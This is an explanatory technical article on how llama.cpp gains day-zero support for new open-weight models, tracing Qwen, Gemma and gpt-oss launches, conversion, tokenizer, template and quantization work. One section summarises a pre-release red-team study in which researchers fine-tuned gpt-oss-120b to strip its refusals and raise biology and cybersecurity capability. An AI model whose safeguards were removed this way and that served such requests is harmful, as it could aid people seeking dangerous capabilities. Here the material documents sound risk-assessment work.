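# Day-zero llama.cpp support for open-weight models: Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss

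## What llama.cpp needs before it can run a new model

llama.cpp is an open-source program in C and C++ that runs language models on ordinary computers. It works with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. On their own the weights are only large tables of numbers (tensors). To get text out of them, a program has to read them and carry out the model's calculations in the right order, which engineers call inference. Local inference does this on the user's own machine, so the user's text stays there and no company charges for each request.

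Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss are families of open-weight models. Developers usually release such models with code for PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning. llama.cpp does not use that code, so someone has to implement the model's architecture, or design, in C++ before llama.cpp can run the model. Day-zero support means users can run the model in llama.cpp on the day it is released.

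### How the project began

Georgi Gerganov started writing ggml, a small library for tensor arithmetic, in 2022. In March 2023 he told the software podcast Changelog that ggml had been a hobby project and that he had been "a non-believer" in neural networks at the time. To test the library, he used it to rewrite GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and posted the result online, where it attracted almost no interest. A day or two later OpenAI released Whisper, which turns speech into text. Gerganov read its code and judged that he had already written about 90% of what it needed, because Whisper and GPT-2 are both transformers, the layered design behind nearly all current language models.

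Gerganov told Changelog that his method keeps the weights exactly as OpenAI published them and uses C code for the operations that Python code did before. One of the hosts had transcribed an episode on his Mac in about 20 hours with OpenAI's program and in four or five minutes with Gerganov's. This isn't a reliable benchmark, because the host said he might have set up the Python version badly. Gerganov also pointed out that the two programs used different search methods by default, and that his needed less computation.

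llama.cpp followed in March 2023, soon after Meta released its LLaMA models. Meta's code required NVIDIA hardware, as Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, recalls, while Gerganov's stated goal was to run the model on a MacBook. His first description of the program included the words "hacked in an evening - I have no idea if it works correctly." Later that year he founded a company, ggml.ai, to support the work, according to its home page, *AI at the edge*. The company has since joined Hugging Face, which hosts models and maintains the transformers library, and NVIDIA has agreed to buy Hugging Face, as Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, announced. Version 1.0.0 of the program came out only on 13 November 2026, with an announcement by Bevenius (2026), in *llama.cpp v1.0.0*.

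Many people use this code only through other software. Ollama, LM Studio, Jan and GPT4All, which are applications for running models at home, all use ggml, according to Hugging Face's *Introduction to ggml* (2024). Willison notes that for years the project left packaging and ease of use mostly to such tools. llama.cpp's README also lists bindings for many programming languages, including Java and Swift. A model that llama.cpp cannot run is therefore also missing from much other software.

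### From published weights to a running model

llama.cpp reads models in its own file format, GGUF, which holds the weights, the vocabulary and the settings in one file. In the project's earliest format, some of the settings stood in the program's code, and adding a new architecture often broke compatibility with existing files. GGUF, which dates from August 2023, stores settings as named entries, so a new model can bring new entries and leave the old ones alone.

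A Python script does the conversion. According to Hugging Face's *llama.cpp*, the script looks up the architecture's name in the model's configuration, picks the matching converter class, renames and rearranges the tensors, and packs the vocabulary. Whoever adds an architecture writes the class and the table of names. The table is necessary because developers give the same part different names. In llama.cpp's guide to adding a model, for example, GPT-2's `transformer.h.0.ln_1` and another model's `transformer.blocks.0.norm_1` both become `blk.0.attn_norm`.

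If the class is missing, the script stops with an error and produces no file, so the user knows the conversion failed. A script that finishes but writes wrong numbers does more harm. Version 1.1.1, released on 4 December 2026, fixed a fault of this kind in gpt-oss conversion, according to Local Model Watch's *llama.cpp v1.1.1リリース* (2026), a Japanese summary of the release notes. Without showing an error, the script had corrupted the weights of the model's "experts", blocks that the model uses only a few of for each piece of text. Users could have noticed only that the answers were worse than they should have been, and they would have had little to compare them with.

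llama.cpp can't run the converted file until its C++ code describes the model's architecture. A contributor registers the architecture's name, lists its tensors, and specifies how it encodes the position of each word. The contributor then writes the graph, which is the full sequence of operations from input to output. The order of a tensor's dimensions is easy to get wrong because ggml usually lists them in the reverse of PyTorch's order. If the architecture's name is missing, the program stops while loading the model and reports an unknown architecture. A wrong operation in the graph often produces gibberish from the first word, but some mistakes are harder to notice. For example, many models have layers that use only the most recent stretch of text. If the graph leaves out that limit, the output can look normal in a short conversation but become incoherent in a long one.

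Language models take in numbers, so a tokenizer cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece with its number. llama.cpp has its own tokenizer code, which must split text the same way as the model's original tokenizer. Suppose a developer trained a model on numbers split into single digits, but llama.cpp passes it "1234" as one piece. The model still answers fluently because most of the text arrives correctly, but it makes odd mistakes in arithmetic, program code or less common languages. Users tend to blame the model. Developers can easily catch the fault by running the same text through both tokenizers and checking that the two lists of numbers match exactly.

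The graph specifies which operations to perform. A backend, the part of ggml for one kind of hardware or driver, carries them out: CUDA for NVIDIA's graphics processors, Metal for Apple's, Vulkan for those of many makers. A model with an unfamiliar operation needs new code in each backend. Under llama.cpp's guide, contributors can add that code later in a separate pull request (a proposed code change that a maintainer must merge). Until then, ggml can run the missing operation on the main processor, as Hugging Face explains. The output is then correct but slow, because data may have to move between the two processors in layer after layer, and the graphics card is mostly idle. Backends gain missing operations one at a time. For example, a changelog on Hex, the package registry for the Elixir language, lists a single operation, SOLVE_TRI, being added to the backend for Qualcomm's Hexagon chips,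 next to unrelated speed work for CUDA, Metal and SYCL, a backend used mainly for Intel's graphics processors. Faults can also be confined to one kind of hardware. Local Model Watch reports that version 1.1.1 fixed a crash that affected a model called Clef-Flash on ARM processors.

A model that produces good text can still fail as a chat assistant if llama.cpp formats the conversation incorrectly. The model's developers trained it on conversations in one exact layout, with special markers where each speaker begins and ends, and they publish that layout as a chat template. Most templates are small programs written in Jinja, a language designed for Python. llama.cpp has its own Jinja engine, which has lacked some features. According to Local Model Watch, it didn't handle remainders and negative list positions the way Python does until version 1.1.1. A template that relies on a missing feature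 may stop with an error or lay out the conversation wrongly. The user then sees stray markers in the reply, or the model continues past its answer and invents the user's next question.

Tool calls also need a parser for the model's output. To search the web or run a command, the model writes a request as text in its own notation, which the parser turns into a structured call for the application to execute. NewReleases' *github ggml-org/llama.cpp b7426* describes a build that mainly added such a parser, with tests, for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. Without a correct parser, the request appears on the screen as odd text and a coding agent stops working, though ordinary chat seems unaffected.

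Developers need to check all of this against a reference implementation, usually the one in the transformers library, which the Hugging Face announcement quoted by Willison calls the "source of truth" for model definitions. They usually give both programs the same text and compare the probabilities each assigns to every possible next piece of text. Small differences are normal because the programs round at different points. If the gap is large, a developer can use a debugging tool, described in llama.cpp's commit history, that prints every intermediate tensor with its sum, and look for the first layer where the results diverge. Mintlify's *adding models* lists testing as a separate step. llama.cpp's guide tells contributors to check that the main tools work on CUDA, Metal and the CPU, but it sets no numerical tolerance, so a model may count as "working" if it merely produces sensible text.

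Most users then need a smaller file, which is the purpose of quantization: storing each weight in fewer bits. At 16 bits each, 7 billion weights take up 14 gigabytes. Q4_0, one of llama.cpp's older and simpler formats, cuts a tensor into blocks of 32 weights. Each block has one 16-bit scale *d*, and each weight *w* becomes a whole number *q* from −8 to 7, chosen so that

*w* ≈ *d* × *q*.

A block thus takes 16 + 32 × 4 = 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight, and the 14 gigabytes shrink to about 3.9. This introduces a rounding error in nearly every weight, and one unusually large weight increases the errors across its block because it requires a large *d*. Too much compression causes repetition and weaker reasoning, and a user can check whether compression is to blame by trying a larger file of the same model. Newer formats allocate bits more carefully, and since version 1.1.0 the program can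 automatically aim for a chosen average number of bits per weight, according to Local Model Watch's *llama.cpp v1.1.0リリース* (2026).

Volunteers, companies and the project's own organisation, ggml-org, publish GGUF files on Hugging Face. Updating llama.cpp fixes an error in the graph, but an error from conversion remains in every copy that people have already downloaded. After a fix to gpt-oss conversion, Local Model Watch advised users of converted files to convert the model again.

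Finally, the new code has to reach people who do not compile software themselves. llama.cpp's *Releases* lists nine packages for Windows alone in build b9739, from June 2026. For Linux, that build had packages for Vulkan and several other backends but none for CUDA, so a Linux user with an NVIDIA card had to use Vulkan or find another source. People who use applications that carry their own copy of llama.cpp must also wait for that copy to be updated. localLLM, a package for the statistics language R, moved from an April 2026 build to an October one in a single update and gained 38 architectures. Some of its users may have waited months for a model that llama.cpp could already run. *llamafile Reloaded* explains that Mozilla.ai rebuilt its own application partly to shorten this delay. An old copy gives the same unknown-architecture error as before, even if the news describes the model as supported.

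### Familiar and unfamiliar designs

Few models need every one of these steps. Gemma 3 270M, a very small model that Google released in August 2025, needed very little. It uses the design of the earlier Gemma 3 models but has 18 layers, a number that llama.cpp did not yet recognise for that family. llama.cpp's *llama : add 18-layer model type for Gemma 3-270m* added the number and describes this as the only change required. A single command could then download ggml-org's converted file and run it.

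Qwen4-35B-A3B runs on the graph that contributors had written for another model, Qwen4-Exp, but Local Model Watch lists a chat template, a vocabulary and a parser among the additions it needed. When a model adds a few tensors to a known design, a contributor can mark them as optional and have the graph use them when they are present. A developer recommended this in a 2024 discussion on llama.cpp's code site, citing StableLM2 1.6B as the precedent.

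A new design is a much larger job, because it can require a new graph, new operations in every backend and sometimes a new way of storing numbers. For example, gpt-oss required the 4-bit format MXFP4, which llama.cpp's README mentions. This work can't be finished on release day, so users have to wait unless the model's developer shares the design beforehand. Early sharing hardly matters for a model like Gemma 3 270M, since an outsider could make the change within hours of the release.

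### Levels of day-zero support

A launch announcement that promises support in llama.cpp may refer to any of several states, each of which a reader can check.

| Level | How to check it on release day | What users meet if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged | The project's site marks the pull request for the model as merged | An unknown-architecture error |
| Packaged build available | The releases page has a later build for the user's system and backend | Only people who compile the code can run the model |
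| Correct output | Tokens and probabilities match the reference implementation, and tool calls reach the application | Gibberish, stray markers or answers that are slightly worse |
| All input types working | The program accepts images or audio if the model does | Text works and attachments fail |
| Good speed on each backend | The model runs about as fast as others of similar size and design | An idle graphics card and slow replies |

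Input types have their own row because the converter treats a model's image or audio component as a separate class, so contributors can finish text support and leave the rest for later. Models don't always reach the levels in this order, since a model can run quickly on every backend and still give wrong answers on all of them.

Merging and packaging leave dated public records, and anyone with the right hardware can measure speed. Correct output is the hardest to confirm on release day. The corrupted gpt-oss weights, for example, produced no error, and the fix came sixteen months after OpenAI released the model.

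## How Alibaba and Google prepared support for Qwen and Gemma

Alibaba and Google have both had llama.cpp support ready on release day, but they prepared it differently. Developers merged the code for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 in public before the models came out, while the code for Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 became public only on launch day. Merging early gives reviewers and packagers more time, but it also lets everyone see that a model is coming and roughly how it works. Waiting until launch day keeps this secret but leaves users to find many of the remaining faults.

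### Qwen: code before the release

Alibaba had earlier launched models without llama.cpp support. On 28 March 2024 it released Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, its first mixture-of-experts model, a type that also includes gpt-oss. According to Qwen's README, only Transformers and vLLM, an inference program used mainly on servers, could run the model at first, and llama.cpp support would follow "soon".

Alibaba released eight Qwen3 models on 29 April 2025. *Qwen 3 offers a case study* (Willison, 2025) noted that llama.cpp had supported their architecture for about three weeks, since build b5092. Willison called this "an extraordinary level of coordination" because the Qwen team had worked directly with almost all the popular inference programs. He wrote that developers more often upload a model for one kind of hardware, usually NVIDIA's, and wait for the community to convert it for everything else. He was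 writing within hours of the release, so his praise is about availability and is weak evidence that the output was correct.

The converted files were ready too, as several models in ggml-org's *Qwen 3* collection date from 28 April, the day before the launch. A user could therefore download a file and run it with a build that was already weeks old.

Qwen3 was fairly easy to prepare for. In llama.cpp's *llama : Support Qwen3 and Qwen3MoE*, the new converter classes inherit almost everything from Qwen2. The main addition to the graph is a normalization step for queries and keys, the two sets of vectors that a transformer compares to determine which earlier words matter. One co-author of the change uses the name bozheng-hit, and Qwen3's author list includes a Bo Zheng, so at least part of the code probably came from inside Alibaba.

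The first version was incomplete, even with three weeks' lead. Qwen's README now recommends build b5401 or later, 309 build numbers after b5092, for "full support" of Qwen3. It doesn't explain what the earlier builds lacked.

The lead was much shorter for Qwen3.5. JJJYmmm (2026), in *[MODEL] support qwen3.5 series*, opened pull request 19468 on 9 February 2026, and Gerganov merged it the next day. The first Qwen3.5 model came out in mid-February. JJJYmmm evidently belongs to the Qwen team or works closely with it, since the description of one change to the model reads "we decided to simplify it in the official weights". JJJYmmm had also tested the code with text and images on preview weights from the Qwen team.

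Access to those copies mattered because someone working from the previous model could not have guessed everything that had changed in Qwen3.5. Another contributor, pwilkin, had already opened two pull requests for it without having the weights. JJJYmmm listed what the real model did differently, including how it first splits text, encodes positions and arranges some of its weights.

The review also improved the converted files before anyone published them. Gerganov noticed that the new code made needless copies of data in some layers, a problem inherited from the earlier Qwen3-Next. Suppose a layer has to match two sets of keys, A and B, with four sets of values. The order of the weights required A, A, B, B, but ggml's built-in repetition produces A, B, A, B, so the code built the first pattern explicitly.

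Reordering the weights during conversion removes the need for this, but Gerganov warned that doing it later would be "a breaking change", because files already on people's computers would have the old order. JJJYmmm reordered them immediately, since no Qwen3.5 files were in circulation yet, and confirmed that the results stayed the same.

Alibaba had also simplified the model's weight layout to suit llama.cpp. JJJYmmm credited this change to an attempt a month earlier by the llama.cpp developer ngxson to improve Qwen3-Next. A model's developer can make such a change only while it can still alter the official weights.

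### Gemma: code on launch day

Google's Gemma 3 came out in March 2025, and its llama.cpp code appeared with it in pull request 12343. Text worked through the usual tools. Images needed a separate conversion script and program, and *llama : Add Gemma 3 support (+ experimental vision capability)* described image support as "very experimental, only used for demo purpose". The converter accepted tensor names from what a comment calls an "old HF model", which suggests that the author had worked with an earlier, unreleased copy of Gemma 3.

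The secrecy is easier to see with Gemma 4, which Google released on 2 April 2026. That afternoon ngxson (2026) opened pull request 21309 with a title about fixing file conversion for models with audio and vision. The description mentioned only a conversion bug, and the branch was called "fix_nextg_model". ngxson merged the pull request the same day, then renamed it *model: support gemma 4 (vision + moe, no audio)*. The commit history kept the old title, so searching commit titles for "Gemma 4" misses the commit that added support for it.

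Packaged builds lagged slightly behind the source code. Build b8635, made before the merge, stopped with the unknown-architecture error when users tried to load Gemma 4. Unsloth, a company that publishes converted models and a desktop application, temporarily set its installer to compile llama.cpp from the newest source code. This caused other errors, because part of the installer looked for a packaged release called "master" and found none. Build b8637 contained the Gemma 4 code, and Unsloth returned to packaged builds the same day, 2 April.

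Users could run Gemma 4 with text and images from a packaged build on the day of release. Audio support was missing, but ngxson said a later pull request would add it.

### Gemma 4's first weeks

By 7 April the developer of another program, hypura, had counted seven follow-up patches to Gemma 4 support.

| Part | Pull request | Why it needed work |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | 21326 | It sets the layout of every conversation |
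| Tokenizer | 21343 | llama.cpp cut some text into different pieces (tokens) from those the model learned |
| Logit softcapping | 21390 | llama.cpp did not read the model's own limit on its output scores |
| Newline handling | 21406 | Line breaks needed a splitting rule of their own |
| Tool-call parser | 21418 | Gemma 4 writes tool calls in a notation other than JSON |
| Byte tokens | 21488 | The model spells some rare characters byte by byte, and llama.cpp has to join the bytes |
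| Start token | 21500 | The converted file did not ask for the marker that should open every text |

Some of these faults are hard to notice in use. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit, *z*, and softcapping squeezes each score into a fixed range:

*z′* = *c* × tanh(*z* / *c*)

Here *c* is the cap, and *z′* always lies between −*c* and *c*. A higher *z* always gives a higher *z′*, so a wrong cap changes the candidates' probabilities but not their order. A tester who always picks the most likely token would see no difference. Chat programs usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so with a wrong cap their answers would be somewhat more or less varied than Google intended.

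A fault in the handling of the start token got through review. ngxson had set the converter so that llama.cpp would not add the token automatically, because the chat template already adds it. A reviewer objected that the setting exists for uses without a template, such as plain text completion. ngxson replied that the Transformers version didn't add the token automatically either, and the reviewer accepted this. Pull request 21500 reversed the decision within days. It also made llama.cpp handle model files made before the change, so users did not have to download the model again.

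Tool calls needed the largest repair. On 4 April, *common : add gemma 4 specialized parser* (aldehir, 2026) replaced the general-purpose parser with one written for Gemma 4. The original code had put tool results in the user's turn, while Google's formatting guide puts them in the model's. The model also kept writing after a tool call because llama.cpp did not recognize one of its stop markers.

According to Google's guide, the model's reasoning must stay in the conversation between tool calls, but Google's official templates removed it. aldehir wrote an alternative template that kept the reasoning, and several users reported much better results with it.

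Three days later, people in the same discussion were still trying to work out why the 26-billion-parameter version often skipped its reasoning when they used it with Pi, a coding agent. One user ran the original weights in Transformers and saw the same inconsistency, which suggested that llama.cpp and quantization weren't the cause. Putting "Hello there!" before Pi's instructions was enough to bring the reasoning back, which made it hard to identify another cause. Gerganov found a possibly relevant note in Google's public documentation but wrote that he wasn't sure how to read it. Private preparation had evidently not settled how the model was supposed to behave in this case.

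By 11 April developers had merged several more corrections, including another tokenizer fix, this time with tests, and changes to the image padding token and the new parser. They had also added fast attention code to the SYCL backend for a vector size of 512, which Gemma 4 uses in some layers. The model may have run more slowly on Intel GPUs until then.

Llama.cpp did not support multi-token prediction for Gemma 4 until June 2026. With this technique, a model drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them together, which is faster than producing them one at a time. Google's launch preparation was one obstacle, but llama.cpp also lacked the feature in April. It arrived in build b9180 on 16 May, according to *Qwen3.6 27B MTP GGUF*, a page for a converted Qwen model that advertises a 2.5-times speed-up. Early versions crashed when users combined the feature with images. Support for Gemma 4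 followed about three weeks after b9180.

### Early testing and secrecy

Because Qwen3 support was added in public, anyone reading llama.cpp's changes in April 2025 could learn that Qwen3 was coming in an ordinary and a mixture-of-experts version, and that both resembled Qwen2. The code usually lists the number of layers for each size of a model, but that list was empty for Qwen3. Readers could not tell how many models there would be, how large they were or how well they performed. The changes revealed little of importance because the design was familiar, but a company whose main news was the design itself would reveal much more by adding support this way.

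Publishing the code early also has limited benefit, because outsiders can't test a model's output until they have the weights. Three weeks gives people time to review the code, build packages and update applications that carry their own copy of llama.cpp, but only the few people with preview weights can check that the output is right. This may be why Qwen3 needed a later build for full support despite its long lead time.

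Secrecy does not fully explain Gemma 4's faults either, because Google could have kept the code private and still given the weights to more testers. The usual comparison with the original tokenizer, run on text with rare characters and blank lines, would probably have exposed the tokenizer faults before launch. A test conversation with a tool call could have shown the misplaced results and the missing stop marker. The skipped reasoning was harder to foresee, because with Pi it depended on the exact wording of the instructions.

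The number of fixes is therefore a poor way to compare the two routes. Qwen3 was a small change to a design that llama.cpp already ran, and it accepted only text. Gemma 4 needed support for images, audio and a new notation for tool calls. Qwen3.5 would be a fairer comparison, but its code built on months of earlier work on Qwen3-Next. The public route helps most clearly with decisions that are hard to reverse, such as the order of weights in a file, because correcting them before release takes almost no work.

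### Where preparation fell short

Alibaba prepared less well for Qwen3-Next, which it released in September 2025. vLLM (2025) announced support on 11 September, but llama.cpp had no pull request for the model. Most of the model's layers used gated DeltaNet, a form of attention that keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing each word with all earlier ones, and llama.cpp lacked some of the operations it needed. Weekly Project News, a newsletter that covers llama.cpp activity, reported that the work was expected to take months.

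pwilkin took it on in pull request 16095. Impatient users could compile the unfinished branch, and lefromage (2025), in *Qwen3 Next 80B A3B Instruct GGUF*, published files on 19 October that worked only with it. The results were unreliable for a time. When SkyMind, in *Qwen/Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking*, asked a group that converts models for a version of this one, the group refused until the code was merged, because even the smaller models broke down completely after 139 tokens. The history in llama.cpp's *model : Qwen3 Next* includes a step labelled "BROKEN: chunking" and a question about whether someone had transposed a matrix. The merge came in late November, about eleven weeks after the release.

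pwilkin's weeks of work later helped Alibaba. JJJYmmm called it "a huge stepping stone" for the Qwen3.5 code, which was merged within a day of being submitted. So part of the preparation for Qwen3.5 had happened in public, on a model that people were already waiting to use.

Qwen3-VL, a family of models that accept images, was released on 23 September 2025 (Willison, *qwen3 vl*), also without llama.cpp support. JJJYmmm, Thireus and colleagues wrote that support, and Thireus (2025) was adapting the code for a related program on 30 October, more than five weeks after the release. Having a contributor with links to Alibaba evidently did not guarantee day-zero support.

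In August 2026 Alibaba released two Qwen3.8 models of very different sizes. The larger has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses the architecture of Qwen3.5, so vLLM could run it on 12 August without changes to vLLM's model code, and llama.cpp already had most of what it needed. The obstacle was memory, because almost nobody has a home computer with enough for even the smallest version. According to Unsloth's *Qwen3.8*, the full 16-bit version takes 4.9 terabytes. Standard llama.cpp can run a version of about 508 gigabytes, and the smallest version, at 397 gigabytes, needs Unsloth's modified copy of llama.cpp.

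The 27-billion-parameter model followed on 14 August and runs on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory or more. NVIDIA announced day-zero support in llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio, and measured 131 tokens per second on one GeForce RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, using 4-bit weights and multi-token prediction. Although llama.cpp could run both models, day-zero support was useful to far more people for the 27-billion-parameter one.

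The official model cards barely show this difference. Qwen's card for the larger model lists vLLM, SGLang and TokenSpeed, all server programs. The card for the 27B version, reproduced in Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B-FP8*, adds Transformers. Neither list includes llama.cpp, although the 27B model ran in it from the first day.

A third model released that month, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had a new architecture that llama.cpp did not yet support. Converted files appeared on Hugging Face, including vumpt's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF*. *Qwen3.8 Flash Next APEX GGUF* warned that its files would not load in standard builds because the necessary code was only in pull request 27742, which the project had not yet merged. 0dev's *llama.cpp Merges Support for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next Model* reported the merge before the end of August. If that date is right, the wait was a few weeks at most, far shorter than for Qwen3-Next.

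## How OpenAI's gpt-oss was made ready

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. As with Gemma, the llama.cpp code for them became public only on launch day, whereas the code for Qwen3 was public three weeks before its launch. Supporting gpt-oss also took more work than supporting Qwen3, because the gpt-oss models used a new number format, new operations and a new conversation layout.

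### Launch day

According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the company had "partnered ahead of launch" with llama.cpp, Ollama, LM Studio, vLLM, Hugging Face and nine cloud and hosting companies. Willison tried several of these options on launch day and described the results in *OpenAI’s new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good* (2025). LM Studio and Ollama both ran gpt-oss-20b once he had updated them. Developers had merged llama.cpp's own pull request, number 15091, less than an hour before he wrote about it. The pull request changed 83 files in 48 commits. LM Studio uses ggml, so its developers had probably received the code before the public.

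Willison hoped that Homebrew, a package manager popular on Macs, would have a working llama.cpp build "within the next day or so". Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) already gave the Homebrew command and promised good performance on Metal, CUDA and Vulkan "right from the day-0 release". A Mac user who ran that command right away could have installed a build that didn't recognize the model.

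Details of the design leaked even though the code was held back. In one example in OpenAI's announcement, a user tells gpt-oss-120b that details about it have leaked "in the last couple days". The model searches the web and finds an article that correctly lists its 36 layers, 128 experts per layer and four active experts. The announcement does not link the leak to the inference projects.

### New parts of the design

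llama.cpp already supported much of the gpt-oss architecture, including its mixture-of-experts design and the kind of limit that makes half of its layers attend only to the most recent 128 tokens. The new operations were in the attention and expert layers.

In ordinary attention, a transformer gives every visible token a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each attention head in gpt-oss also has a learned number, *b*, in the denominator:

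*aᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*) / (exp(*b*) + Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*))

Here *sᵢ* is the score of token *i* and *aᵢ* is its share. Suppose only two tokens are visible, both with a score of 0. Ordinary attention gives each of them 50%. If *b* is 2, each gets about 11% and the other 79% goes to no token, so the head can effectively ignore the text. Engineers call this an attention sink. A program that left out *b* would still produce text, but it would compute the wrong shares in every layer.

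The expert layers in gpt-oss use a variant of SwiGLU, a common activation function, that limits extreme values and adds a residual connection. OpenAI's model card describes this variant as "unconventional". llama.cpp's developers wrote a single combined operation for it, `swiglu_oai`. They also wrote `add_id`, which adds the biases of the experts selected for each token.

OpenAI trained the models on a conversation format called Harmony. Many chat templates have only user and assistant roles, sometimes with a system message and tool results. Harmony adds a developer role, and the model sorts its output into channels: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" mostly for tool calls and "final" for the answer. An application should normally display only the final channel. Before the next turn, it should also drop the reasoning from earlier answers, because OpenAI trained the model on conversations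 without it. It must keep the reasoning during a series of tool calls, however. To support Harmony, llama.cpp needed new special tokens in the vocabulary, a template and a parser that separates the channels.

### Fitting the smaller model into 16 gigabytes

OpenAI designed gpt-oss-20b to run on machines with 16 GB of memory. At 16 bits per weight, its 21 billion weights would take 42 GB, so OpenAI stored most of them in MXFP4. Like Q4_0, MXFP4 represents each weight as a short code multiplied by a scale that a block of 32 weights shares. *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (2023) describes this scheme for a family of formats.

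In MXFP4, *P* can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign (*CertiSum*, 2026). *X* is always a power of two. It is usually the largest power of two that does not exceed the block's largest weight, divided by four (*Cruella*, 2026). If the largest weight is 0.7, that power is 0.5 and *X* is 0.125. The weight 0.7 is 5.6 times *X*, which rounds to 6, so the program reads it back as 0.75. A weight of 0.3 in the same block comes back as 0.25. MXFP4's possible values are closer together near zero, unlike Q4_0's, which are evenly spaced.

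The 32 codes take 16 bytes and the scale takes one, so a block needs 17 bytes, or 4.25 bits per weight. At that rate 21 billion weights would need about 11.2 GB. ggml-org's *gpt-oss-20b-GGUF* has a file of 12.1 GB, because only the expert layers use MXFP4. A user commenting on *guide : running gpt-oss with llama.cpp*, the project's official instructions, noticed that ggml-org had stored some of the other tensors in Q8_0, an 8.5-bit format, and some at 32 bits. The parameter counts in OpenAI's model card allow a rough check:

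| Part of gpt-oss-20b | Parameters | As OpenAI published it | In ggml-org's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert layers | 19.1 billion | 4.25 bits each, 10.2 GB | 4.25 bits each, 10.2 GB |
| Attention and embeddings | 1.8 billion | 16 bits each, 3.6 GB | About 8.5 bits each, 1.9 GB |
| Total | 20.9 billion | 13.8 GB | 12.1 GB |

Ollama's download was 14 GB, which suggests that it kept the second group at 16 bits.

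The model also needs memory for the conversation. For each token, a full-attention layer stores 512 numbers as keys and 512 as values, which takes 2,048 bytes at 16 bits per number. Twelve of the 24 layers keep the whole conversation, so the maximum of 131,072 tokens takes another 3.2 GB. The other twelve need almost no memory because they attend to only the last 128 tokens. The total is about 15.3 GB before any working memory, so the official guide advises owners of 16 GB graphics cards to limit conversations to 32,000 tokens.

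A 16 GB Mac has even less room, because the guide recommends using at most 70% of a Mac's memory. That is 11.2 GB, less than the file itself, so part of the model has to run on the main processor. One user measured the slowdown on a PC with a 20 GB AMD card. It generated about 94 tokens per second with the whole model on the card, 60 with the experts of four layers on the main processor, and 20 with all the experts there. The model can run in 16 GB, as OpenAI says, but on many machines only with a shorter conversation or slower replies.

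Most compressed models are less precise copies of an original, but OpenAI trained gpt-oss in its final stage with the expert weights already in MXFP4 and published them that way. llama.cpp's converter rearranges the data but is supposed to preserve every value. *Gpt OSS 20B MXFP4 GGUF*, a page for another converted file, quotes Gerganov as saying "we don't mess with the bits and their placement". The page's publisher had tried expanding the expert weights to 32 bits and compressing them again, and found the result was worse.

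### Who contributed what

The merge message for pull request 15091, shown next to the *quantize* tool in a copy of llama.cpp's code, lists steps in the work. It refers to smaller pull requests numbered between 1 and 13, at a time when llama.cpp's public numbering had passed 15,000, so the developers had evidently been working in a private copy. One step reads "compat with new checkpoint", so they probably had more than one early version of the weights. Another records that the model's raw scores matched those from the latest Transformers code, and a third corrects the activation function "to match reference".

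One of the main authors, Xuan Son Nguyen, worked at Hugging Face and later wrote the Gemma 4 support as ngxson. The message also credits Diego Devesa, a llama.cpp developer known as slaren. Gerganov co-wrote parts of the code. ggml.ai had not yet joined Hugging Face at the time. Hugging Face's launch post also thanked Nguyen and several colleagues for work that included llama.cpp support.

NVIDIA's part is less clear, but it seems to have contributed mainly to speed. llama.cpp's *readme : update hot topics* announced gpt-oss support with a link labelled "Collaboration with NVIDIA". The linked NVIDIA post lists two recent contributions to llama.cpp and ggml: support for CUDA Graphs, which lets a graphics card run a long series of operations with less overhead, and changes that reduce the load on the main processor. Both can speed up other models too. The merge message does not identify any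 co-author as an NVIDIA employee, but it mentions a fix for CUDA Graphs, which the expert biases in gpt-oss had disabled.

OpenAI provided the early weights and reference material to check them against. At launch it published reference implementations for PyTorch and Apple's Metal, its tokenizer, and a Python and Rust library that formats conversations in Harmony. The llama.cpp merge message does not identify any co-author as an OpenAI employee. By contrast, vLLM (2025) thanked OpenAI staff by name for their partnership on its gpt-oss support.

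### Testing the weights for misuse

Anyone who can download a model can retrain it, and OpenAI could not recall gpt-oss or add safeguards after release. Before the launch, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore used OpenAI's own training tools, as a well-funded attacker might, to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to answer specialist questions using a web browser, and for cybersecurity they trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

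The retrained model generally scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology training improved results considerably, largely by removing refusals and adding browsing. The cybersecurity training barely helped, and the model solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

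The comparison with other open-weight models is weaker than the one with o3. The researchers did not give those models the same training, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from them and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was. They may also have underestimated gpt-oss itself, because their training sets were small and their tools simple.

### What remained unfinished

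Chat worked on launch day, but tool calls were unreliable. Weekly Project News described a bug in which a tool call could crash llama.cpp's server because a parser stopped before the end of the model's output. Turning off the Jinja template avoided the crash but also disabled tools. In another report, switching between OpenAI's three levels of reasoning effort had no effect.

On 20 August developers fixed a subtler Harmony fault. The template ended an answer with one marker when it was the latest message and another when it was part of the history. llama.cpp found each new message by comparing the conversation with and without it, so the markers' different lengths made it cut the text in the wrong place. According to llama.cpp's *chat* commit, the next message then began with a damaged marker.

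Other programs had trouble too. In *OpenAI GPT-OSS open weights model released*, ndurner quotes a warning from Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience, that "performance and correctness can vary a bit across providers and runtimes". OpenAI later published a script for testing implementations. In the discussion under the official guide, a user who ran the script against llama.cpp reported failures and asked others to reproduce them.

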